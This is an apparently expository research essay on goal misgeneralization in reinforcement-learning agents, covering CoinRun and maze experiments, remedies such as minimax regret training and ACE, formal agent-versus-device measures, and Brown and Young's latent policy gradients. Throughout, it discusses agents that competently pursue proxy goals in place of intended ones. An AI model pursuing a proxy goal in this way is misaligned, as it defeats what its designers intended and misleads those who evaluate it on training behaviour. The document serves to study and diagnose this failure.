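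A simple detector shows why copies might matter. Suppose it adds up seven inputs, six for the dish and one for the cheese, after multiplying each by a weight that starts at zero. While the cheese is on the dish, all seven inputs are identical, so each training step changes all seven weights by the same amount. Because six of these equal weights belong to the dish, the detector responds six times as strongly to the dish as to the cheese when the two are apart. With only one copy of the dish input, the two responses would be equal, and training on a few levels that separate the objects could make the detector favour the cheese. Real networks are more complicated, but training probably pushes them in the same direction.

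The copies did not change the reward, the mazes, the true goal or the proxy goal, and they gave the agent no new information. The two goals alone therefore give no reason to expect any effect, but one can predict its direction from how easily the network can pick up each feature. Of the experiments on training data, this one most clearly favours the correlation account.

The regret methods were much less sensitive to the number of copies. They still found the distinguishing levels and gave them more weight, because regret depends on how much reward the agent misses, regardless of which feature misled it.

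### Working out what the reward meant

All the methods so far need correct rewards in the separated levels. Armstrong and colleagues trained a coin-seeking CoinRun agent without them, using ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"). The agent first trained with the coin at the end of each level. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. It moved mostly to the right and stored the pictures from the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded pictures from training and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

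Outsiders can't check how ACE arrives at the hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues say it relies on diversification and cite DivDis, a published method of this kind. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, all of which must fit the labelled training data. A penalty reduces how well each output can be predicted from the others on new, unlabelled data. In CoinRun, two outputs could both predict reward perfectly while the coin stood by the wall. They could become less alike on pictures that show only the coin or only the wall if one output followed the coin and the other followed the wall.

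A person then looked at one high-scoring picture for each hypothesis and chose the correct hypothesis. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels with that hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two hypotheses. It collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 71.70% for the version with the human choice, so about half the improvement came without human feedback.

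The method therefore needs no new reward labels, but the full version needs one new piece of information about the reward, because unlabelled data cannot show that the designers wanted the coin. A single choice between the two hypotheses was enough here because one of them was correct. If the coin had always coincided with several other features, both hypotheses might have been wrong.

A language model can supply some of this information instead. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 sample runs from a partly trained maze agent. In 80% of queries, its output noted that the cheese and its location coincided. They then had GPT-4 compare runs in mazes with the cheese in random places, trained a reward model on its preferences, and used that model as the reward while the agent finished training in the original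 mazes. The agent got more cheese in test mazes for seven of the ten region sizes. It didn't improve when the cheese had always been in the corner, because the two are never apart in those mazes and a better reward can't train the agent to distinguish them.

### What the remedies need to know

None of these remedies requires knowing the agent's goal. Randomizing the coin requires knowing that the coin and the end of the level coincide. ACE searches for different features that could explain the same rewards, without using the original agent's goal. Minimax regret training doesn't even require knowing which features coincide. Its theorems mention a proxy goal, but the training program never uses one. It does require correct rewards and a good estimate of the best possible return, and it can only use levels that the generator or the edits can produce.

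The main practical difficulty is that designers, as Shah and colleagues point out, would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deploying an agent, including changes in features that stayed fixed throughout training. People often fail to do this even with image classifiers.

Describing the proxy as a goal still helped with diagnosis. A low return in the separated levels could mean that the agents had become incompetent there, so the minimax regret researchers also scored them on the proxy, for instance by whether they reached the corner or the dish. Agents with low true returns had high proxy returns, so they could still navigate and needed different training levels more than better navigation.

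The goal account is less helpful for predicting how well a remedy will generalize. If an agent has learned to get the coin or the cheese, it should do so wherever the object is. Agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of a CoinRun level did, while agents that had seen cheese only in a small region of the maze did not. The difference between the two networks' visual inputs could explain both results, but nobody predicted them on that basis. Researchers could test this explanation by retraining the maze agent with the cheese in the same 5 × 5 region but with a view always centred on the mouse. If the explanation is right, the agent should get much better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze.

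## Scoring behaviour as an agent's or a device's

Scoring an agent on a proxy requires choosing the proxy in advance. Langosco and colleagues use a more general test, which counts a case as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is easier to predict as the pursuit of some reward than as the output of a fixed rule.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation of this kind. A device description lists which output follows each input, while an agent description names what the system optimizes. The same system can have both. For a thermostat, "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants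 to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

Every network in the earlier sections is a device in this sense. The open question is whether describing a network as an agent is simpler than describing it as a device, which is close to the standard proposed at the start.

### The definition

Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. Langosco and colleagues compute two probabilities for it:

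$$A(\tau)=\sum_R c_R\,P(\tau\mid R),\qquad D(\tau)=\sum_d c_d\,P(\tau\mid d).$$

The first sum is for agents. In it, $R$ is a possible reward function, $c_R$ is its weight before we see the run, and $P(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that something pursuing $R$ produces $\tau$. The second sum is for devices, where $d$ is a fixed policy, $c_d$ is its weight, and $P(\tau\mid d)$ is the probability that it produces $\tau$. Each sum is a mixture, a weighted average over hypotheses. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low in the new environment and $A(\tau)>D(\tau)$ on average over its runs there. If we start with even odds, the probability that we are watching an agent is $A(\tau)/(A(\tau)+D(\tau))$.

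The definition does not specify how skilfully an agent pursues $R$. In their worked example, Langosco and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action otherwise, and they average over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1.

### The gridworld scores

The example uses a 20 × 20 grid and four kinds of run. The scores are negative natural logarithms, so a lower score means a better prediction, and a difference of $x$ between two scores means odds of $e^x$ to 1.

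| Behaviour | Agent score | Device score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 for an agent |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for an agent |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for a device |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 for an agent |

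The second row is goal misgeneralization and the third is a capability failure. For the third, the paper reports a probability of 0.0674 that the run came from an agent, or odds of about 14 to 1 against. Rounding in the two scores can explain the difference.

The device verdict on the wandering policy is weaker than it looks, because the device mixture does no better than guessing and the agent mixture does slightly worse. The policy makes up to 50 random moves in four directions, and a pure guess at 50 such moves scores $50\ln 4=69.3$. Orseau and colleagues got much the same result for 100 random moves, with scores of 141.6 for a device and 144.1 for an agent, against 138.6 for guessing. In these cases "device" means only that the agent description failed, since no simple rule explains the behaviour either.

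The misgeneralizing policy's 8 million to 1 comes from a script that Langosco and colleagues wrote to imitate what their maze agents seemed to do. The script takes the shortest path to the old goal. They didn't train a network for this experiment. The result shows that the calculation detects goal-seeking that someone deliberately programmed. They never scored the CoinRun agent or the maze networks, so no one has checked whether the best-known cases meet the definition. Coauthor David Krueger proposed the definition after the first version of the paper had presented the cases.

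### Which devices are allowed

According to the paper's appendix, a device in the gridworld responds only to the type of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal), where "in front" means in the direction of its last move. The agents, by contrast, have information about their own position and the goal's. A device can't head for a particular empty square in the open because it doesn't distinguish between empty squares.

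The correlation account also covers rules that such devices can't follow. "Step towards the top-right corner unless a wall is in the way" is a response to features and would predict many of the same runs, but the device mixture gives it no weight because none of its devices can detect where the corner is. The odds of 8 million to 1 therefore count against only one narrow class of feature responses.

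A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose something moves through a winding passage one square wide, making 25 moves right and 5 moves up where a step blocks the way. The passage has 31 squares, any of which could be the goal. At every point only one move leads to the far end, so an agent heading there fits the whole run. Averaged over $\epsilon$, this agent gives the run a probability of 1/31, and its share of the weight is also 1/31. The other goals add a little, so the agent mixture gives the run a probability of about 1 in 950.

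Orseau and colleagues spread the weight of the device mixture over every possible table from contexts to actions, where a context is the square in front plus the last move. If a context comes up $n$ times and the same one of four actions always follows, it contributes

$$\frac{3!\;n!}{(n+3)!}.$$

In the passage, 20 moves follow "empty square, last move right", 5 follow "wall, last move right" and 5 follow "wall, last move up". These contribute factors of 1/1,771, 1/56 and 1/56, whose product is about 1 in 5.6 million. The scores favour an agent over a device by almost 6,000 to 1.

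Suppose the only devices allowed are the 12 of the form "press one direction unless it is blocked, then press another". Two of them fit every move: "right unless blocked, then up" and, because the ceiling is low, "up unless blocked, then right". The device mixture now gives the run a probability of $\tfrac{2}{12}\times\tfrac{1}{31}$, or 1 in 186, and the device explanation is favoured by about 5 to 1, although the behaviour and the possible goals are the same as before. "Press right unless blocked" is a short description, but the first device mixture had to learn the response to each context separately.

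More runs through the same passage would hardly change the second verdict, because both descriptions predict every move there equally well. A level where their predictions differ would change it, such as the earlier pocket with its exit on the left. Suppose the agent made 30 moves that fit the rule and then 10 moves back to the left to get out. Under the rule, those 10 moves would have to be slips, which makes the run about 50 trillion times less probable than it is for an agent that knows the way. Evidence of this kind would outweigh any reasonable disagreement about the weights. The gain comes from choosing a level that separates the two descriptions, though, and the result would be clear without computing a score.

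The classification also depends on the goals in the agent mixture. Orseau and colleagues scored a run that heads for one balloon and then turns to another, with lower scores meaning a better fit. When the mixture allowed an occasional change of goal, the agent score was 30.3, against 64.5 for a device, so the run was classified as an agent's. Without that allowance, the agent score was 92.1 and the run was classified as a device's. Langosco and colleagues left the allowance out. The maze agent trained with cheese in a 5 × 5 region may change course between cheese and corner, so it could count as an agent if the mixture allows changes of goal and as a device if it doesn't.

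Langosco and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a useful prior over objectives (the weights $c_R$) is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. A program can find the best route to every possible goal in the gridworld, but for CoinRun it would have to find the best way to play for every candidate reward.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

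When a run scores as an agent's, the next step is to infer the agent's goal, but several goals may fit equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has the same problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two causes. Some reward functions differ only in their units or by a constant, and lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Others lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

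Their example of the second cause is an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may get a reward only at $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square $y$ and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. In one altered maze, the agent goes to $y$ because $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11. Langosco and colleagues point to the same cause for goal misgeneralization.

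Amin and Singh show that experimenters who can freely change where each action leads can recover the agent's reward function, apart from its units. The experimenters find the best and worst squares by having the agent choose between pairs, then have it choose between each remaining square and a gamble over those two. For 400 squares and a precision of 1%, this takes about 25 experiments. But the procedure assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every altered environment. A trained network might not pursue anything consistently once the environment changes, so the method identifies a goal only if we already accept that the network has one.

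The problem is much worse without that assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a policy as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Any reward function fits any policy if we can choose the planner freely. The CoinRun agent could want the coin and be very bad at turning back, or it could want to avoid the end of the level and always choose the worst way to do it.

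Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because some of the simplest pairs of planner and reward would fit any behaviour. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy, so it is effectively a device. Another rewards whatever the policy does, so "move right" becomes a goal by definition. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. Orseau and colleagues make one such assumption, that agents are nearly optimal but make random mistakes.

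Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary patients, and must now treat patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, the first treatment helps 20% of the new patients and the second helps 80%. Under the other, the first helps 80% and the second 40%. We know that the AI wants to help as many patients as possible, but we can't predict which treatment it will choose without knowing which model it believes. Similarly, knowing that an agent wants to reach the end of the level isn't enough to predict where it will go when the end looks different from before.

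### Later measures

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the device mixture and compare the agent description with random behaviour instead. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the action taken in situation $s_t$, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the policy's own runs. The model policy $\pi_\beta$ favours actions that are good for $U$, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens this preference. If a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the score is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2+\ln2=0.19$. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2=0.69$.

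A mouse with the reflex "turn to the side that smells of cheese" would also score 0.69. The measure compares behaviour with random movement, so it shows that the behaviour depends systematically on the cheese, but not whether a goal or a feature response explains it better. The choice of variables raises the same difficulty as the choice of devices. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the allowed utility functions are flexible enough. For example, a CoinRun agent that always pressed right would get a perfect score for the goal of pressing right.

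The measure also applies only to the environments where it is computed. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end would score the same. MacDermott and colleagues, citing the Langosco cases, suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behaviour when the environment changes, but they leave this to future work.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow, on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is full use of those abilities. This helps identify failures of capability, since an agent can do a task badly and still score 1. But a low score for the intended goal isn't enough to tell whether the agent is pursuing another one.

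An agent can also score highly when some of its moves are responses to a feature rather than to the goal. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in the grid that their language model had to cross. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, so any measure based on performance would rate it as strongly goal-directed. Yet it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

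They also scored moves against the map they decoded from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to that map. This suggests that many apparent failures to pursue the goal were mistakes about the layout, which a score based on behaviour alone can't detect. But the decoded maps are blurry, and some moves may match them by chance.

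Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such score can be objective, because it measures how well a formal model fits a system. They also point out that the models rarely make clear how specific a goal is, for example whether a mouse wants cheese in general or this piece now. Orseau and colleagues accept the first point and call their definition relative to the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise allows many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

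The scores aren't arbitrary, because two people who agree on the goals, the devices and their weights must get the same odds. A fair test of the correlation account must include devices that respond to the features the network can detect, and use levels where those devices and the goal-seekers behave differently. Brown and Young avoid the choice between agent and device with their scores for objects.

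## A goal as a compressed summary of responses to features

Brown and Young tested each of their maze agents on 276 pairs of objects. They described each agent by giving each of 24 objects a score, so that the agent tended to go to the object with the higher score. This description is shorter than a table showing how often the agent went to each object in every pair.

On the compression view, a goal is a short summary of a long list of an agent's responses to features. We have reason to ascribe the goal when the summary predicts behaviour that wasn't used to construct it.

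### From the intentional stance to real patterns

This view goes back to Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves: tracing the physics of its circuits, following its program, or supposing that it wants to win and working out its best move. Only the third, called the intentional stance, is practical against a good program. For Dennett, it makes no difference whether we talk about the computer's desires or its "goal-specifications", because the calculation is the same.

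Another example in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) resembles the maze agent. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go toward the cheese, even if we know nothing about its training. Dennett bases this confidence on natural selection, which tends to give animals desires that suit their needs. He generalizes this into a rule that we should ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have, and ascribe strange ones only if they have a special explanation.

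Under this rule, the CoinRun agent's goal is to get the coin, which wrongly predicts its behavior once the coin moves. Training fits an agent only to its training levels, so to find out what it will pursue elsewhere, we have to watch it there or know which other features it could have used.

We can also easily ascribe a goal that adds nothing to our understanding of an object's behavior, such as a bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Dennett's example is a lectern that wants to stay where it is, a desire chosen to fit our existing knowledge that the lectern stays put.

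Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact test. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of five black bars with a few stray dots, one can describe the bars briefly and then list the strays. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine strays take about 90 bits, and the whole description is still much shorter than the list.

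Noise quickly reduces the saving. If chance flips a quarter of the dots, even the best code needs about 730 bits. Similarly, the maze agent trained with cheese in a 5 × 5 region reached the cheese in 71.4% of the informative mazes, and knowing this rate shortens a record of its successes and failures by only about 14%. The summary "it goes to the cheese" shortens a record of every move much more, because the walls and the cheese together determine most of the moves in a successful run.

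A more detailed description usually makes fewer errors but takes more work to use. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same data, one using a simple pattern that often fails and the other a complicated one that fails less often, and both can get rich. Similarly, two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires might predict equally well over many years but give different predictions about one important decision. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation is right.

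Dennett argues that we are free to choose whether to describe a system by its goals, but that how well the description predicts is an objective fact. This is a reason to doubt that the preceding point supports Rajcic and Søgaard's view that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, though it might seem to. Suppose Martians could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers. They would still miss something if they didn't notice that the broker could have placed the same order in many other ways with the same effect on the market.

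A short description of an agent's behavior isn't necessarily a goal. "Always press right" is shorter than almost any other description of an agent, but it doesn't name a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a giant table. The first seems more goal-driven. If the rules changed, the two would play differently, because the first would work out moves from the new rules while the second would still look up moves for the old game.

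Some philosophers also question how much compression can establish. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's view that simple models are compressed versions of detailed behaviour. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Millhouse holds that compressibility alone is not enough. McAllister asks how we can tell which of the many patterns in scientific data are evidence of a phenomenon. For trained agents, a test on held-out choices partly answers this question.

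### Twenty-four scores for 276 pairs

Brown and Young trained 298 agents with PPO in mazes of 8 × 8 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent and a coloured shape started on random free squares, so the agent couldn't rely on a fixed location or direction. The shape was a cross, plus, diamond or ring, in red, blue or black. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in sequence. In some runs, the maze also contained a distractor, a second object that wasn't the goal.

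In the tests, each maze contained two different objects. The researchers added green, circles and hollow diamonds to the training colours and shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Red, blue and green each used a single colour channel, which avoided the ambiguity yellow caused in the earlier mazes. The researchers recorded how often the agent reached each object and how often it reached neither.

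They summarized these results with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rank players. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor with a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent mostly ignores the object.

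An agent's preferences might not have fit any set of scores. It could prefer crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, which no single ranking can represent. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three-quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

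The agents' preferences were therefore mostly coherent. Both accounts can explain this, because an agent that responds more strongly to some features than to others will also rank objects consistently. But the result rules out a long list of unrelated responses, which would give no information about the missing pairs.

### What the agents came to prefer

Shape generally affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, while black, the colour of the walls, had little. But this pattern depended on the object an agent was trained on, so "it goes by shape" would have been a good summary of only some agents. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

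Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross pursued crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so nothing in it worked against those preferences.

When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new feature grew less than it otherwise would have. An agent trained on another red object and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross, because it could already find the cross by its colour. In some runs, the reward didn't drop when the training object changed, because the agent was already pursuing one of the new object's features.

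Reversing the order of the objects could change an agent's preferences considerably if the objects shared a feature, but had no strong effect if they didn't. Agents trained on more features also pursued a wider range of objects, but still ignored most of them.

To predict these differences, we need to know which features the agent had already learned to use. The description "it learned to get the red cross" isn't enough, because it applies equally to an agent that had trained on something else first.

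### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It simulates training on a list $w$ of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, instead of training a network with 4.8 million parameters.

Let $\phi$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which features an object has. The model gives the object the value

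$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

so the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of a cross. The saliency matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how much training on one feature changes the value of another.

In a maze with one object, the predicted probability of reaching it is $\Pi=e^v/(1+e^v)$. In a test with objects $a$ and $b$, the probability of reaching $a$ is

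$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The simulated training raises the probability of reaching the rewarded object, but adds a bonus for uncertainty. It increases $\Pi+\tau h(\Pi)$, where $h$ is the entropy, which is highest when $\Pi$ is 50%, and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. Each step changes $w$ in proportion to

$$(1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi.$$

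The first factor reaches zero when $v=1/\tau$, so training stops there. Without the bonus, the value would keep growing. All the steps go in the same direction, $S^{\mathsf T}\phi$, so one can calculate the final weights directly from the starting weights $w_0$:

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi.$$

The weight lists $w$ that give the training object a value of $1/\tau$ form a hyperplane, the ten-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface. The direction $S^{\mathsf T}\phi$ is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so training moves the weights to the nearest point on it, called their projection. A second stage then projects the weights from that point onto the hyperplane for the new object.

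Suppose there are only four features, in the order cross, plus, red and blue. Let $S$ be diagonal with entries 2, 2, 1 and 1, set $1/\tau=5$ and start with all weights at zero. For a red cross, $\phi=(1,0,1,0)$, so $S^{\mathsf T}\phi=(2,0,1,0)$, whose squared length is 5. The update adds $5/5=1$ times this vector, giving $w=(2,0,1,0)$. Multiplying $w$ by $S$ gives a cross a value of 4 and red a value of 1.

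The red cross is then worth 5, the blue cross 4, the red plus 1 and the blue plus 0. If the agent reaches either the blue cross or the red plus, the probability that it is the blue cross is $e^4/(e^4+e^1)$, or about 95%. The shape counts four times as much as the colour, though it is learned only twice as easily in $S$, because $S$ enters both the update and the value.

A second stage reproduces the other findings.

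| Training history | Cross | Plus | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 3.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Blue cross, then red plus | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

After training on the red cross, a red plus is worth 1, so the second stage adds only 4. The value of red rises from 1 to 1.8, and the value of plus reaches 3.2. If the first object is a blue cross, the red plus starts at 0 and the value of plus reaches 4. In every two-stage history, the second update does not lower the values from the first stage, and order matters only when both objects are red.

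A distractor subtracts a term for its own features from the update. If $S$ is diagonal, a feature shared by the goal and the distractor then gains value only in proportion to how often the agent reaches neither. Once the agent nearly always reaches one or the other, further training mainly strengthens the features that distinguish the goal from the distractor.

The model fitted to the real agents predicts less decisive choices than the example does. With its published parameters, the projection formula predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will choose a blue cross over a red plus about 83% of the time. It also predicts that an agent trained on a red diamond will choose a red plus over a blue diamond about two-thirds of the time. The same parameters therefore account for one agent that goes mainly by shape and another that goes mainly by colour.

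### How well the training history predicts preferences

The model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents: 55 in $S$, plus $\tau$ and a common starting value for the weights. Brown and Young compared it with several alternatives. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower is better. For the last column, they fitted each model to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

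| Model | Fitted numbers | Loss for all agents | Loss for two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Same, ignoring the order of training | 57 | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Pairs of features added, diagonal $S$ | 67 | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| Diagonal $S$ | 12 | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Only the last stage of training | 57 | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |
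| Separate feature scores for each agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 | |
| Separate object scores for each agent | 7,152 | 0.0921 | |

The separate object scores come from testing each agent, so they show how well a summary of this kind can fit, rather than how well training predicts the result. Latent policy gradients achieved 79% of these scores' improvement over assuming equal chances, using less than a hundredth as many numbers. Even the version with 12 parameters achieved 69%.

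The predictions also extended to new kinds of training. Parameters fitted only to one-stage agents predicted two-stage agents much better than assuming equal chances did, and parameters fitted without distractors worked almost as well for agents trained with distractors. When the researchers left out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the loss rose only to 0.1532.

For individual choices, Brown and Young report that the model picked the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that weren't near-ties. This falls to 79.03% when they exclude cases where the agent reached neither object and rescale the rest. The lower figure is closer to what the Elo test measured, so the Elo scores did clearly better, at about 90% on held-out pairs, but getting them requires testing the trained agent.

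Ignoring the order of training hardly worsened the overall fit. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains little of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not capture the effect fully. The last column suggests that order matters somewhat more than they conclude. The two models make the same predictions for one-stage agents, so fitting them to those agents should give similar parameters. When the researchers then applied the fitted models to two-stage agents, the gap in fit between the models was about eight times as large as in the overall fit. When fitted to all the data, the model without order can probably compensate by adjusting its other parameters.

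### Translating between goals and features

If the weights start at zero, training on an object with features $\phi$ gives another object, with features $\phi'$, the value

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $SS^{\mathsf T}$ thus measures how similar two objects are for this network. In the example, it counts a shared shape as 4 and a shared colour as 1. We can say that the agent's goal is to reach things similar to a red cross, with $SS^{\mathsf T}$ defining "similar", or that its choices depend on crosses with weight 4 and on red with weight 1. Both descriptions give the same prediction for every pair of objects because they contain the same numbers.

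Here, the goal account and the correlation account can each be restated as the other. A defender of the goal account has to list features and weights to say exactly what the goal is. Predicting a choice under the correlation account means adding up the weights for each object and comparing the totals, which amounts to ranking the objects by value. Dennett made a similar point about the chess computer when he said that the calculation is the same whatever we call the things we ascribe to it.

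Brown and Young describe the learning rule in terms of values and goals, but psychologists can also describe it entirely in terms of cues and associations. Brown and Young note that the rule closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning in animals, in which the strengths of all the cues present add up and learning stops when the total matches the reward. This explains why an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, an effect called blocking. Red blocks learning about the new shape in the same way.

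The fitted similarities also show that our words for an agent's goal can be misleading. Training on a diamond raises the value of a circle about a third as much as it raises the value of a diamond, but barely changes the value of a hollow diamond. Rings are also more similar to hollow diamonds than to circles. The network seems to respond partly to whether a shape is filled. An agent described as wanting diamonds may therefore go to a circle and ignore a hollow diamond, so we would predict its behavior better by describing the feature it responds to than by naming the object it was trained on.

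Dennett similarly argues that a thermostat we describe as believing the room is too cold could use the same mechanism to control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment. Its state becomes more clearly about temperature only when it has more ways to detect temperature and act on it. The maze agents can only see a few pixels and walk, so the tests don't justify attributing to them a goal more specific than the features that predict their choices.

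The translation covers which object an agent reaches, but not how it gets there. The scores contain no information about walls, yet they summarize what happens in thousands of differently arranged mazes because the agent usually finds a route to the object it favours. As in the cheese mazes, the goal description includes this ability to find routes, which has to be added to the feature description separately.

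### What the compression loses

Giving each object a single score hides any effect of the agent's position. Over many random mazes, an agent that always goes to the nearest object would reach every object about equally often. All 24 scores would be about the same and the agent would look indifferent, even though we could predict nearly every choice from the distances. A single score for cheese would also hide that the maze agent is more likely to take cheese near the corner, because the score would average over cheese that the agent usually takes and cheese that it usually ignores.

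When the agent reaches neither object, the scores also don't distinguish a lack of interest in them from a failed attempt to reach one, because both have the same final outcome. A record of the agent's path could help tell these cases apart.

Adding up feature scores also loses some information. Scoring each object separately gave a loss of 0.0921, compared with 0.1247 for scoring each feature. Some of the gap reflects the larger number of scores, but an agent's preference for a red cross may also be stronger or weaker than the sum of its preferences for red and for crosses. Allowing for pairs of features improved the model with a diagonal $S$, which supports this explanation.

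Brown and Young tested only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The strong influence of shape may be specific to convolutional networks, which other researchers had already found to favour shape over colour when classifying images. The model also needs objects with known features, so it can't represent the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right, which doesn't belong to any object.

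Brown and Young also used only one random seed for each training history. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this, since the same features appear in different combinations. Those combinations help estimate how salient features are on average, but they don't show how much two agents with the same history would differ. Some of the model's remaining error may therefore come from chance in training, which a better theory of features could not remove. Training several agents on each history and comparing their Elo scores would show how much of the error comes from chance.

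## Does saying "it learned the wrong goal" add anything? The arguments

When an agent only has to choose between two objects, a ranking of goals and a list of feature weights can predict the same choices. People who disagree about the word "goal" mostly disagree about what else it implies. Some think it identifies a more dangerous kind of failure, while others think it makes us imagine an object inside the network that isn't there.

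### A separate kind of failure

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category because it has its own causes and poses its own problems.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives two conditions for goal misgeneralization: training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and it must contain a proxy for the intended goal. In CoinRun, training on more levels with the coin at the far wall makes the agent more competent, but it doesn't separate reaching the coin from reaching the wall. This is a good reason to distinguish competent failures from incompetent ones, but it doesn't favour the goal account, because the proxy also explains the failure on the correlation account.

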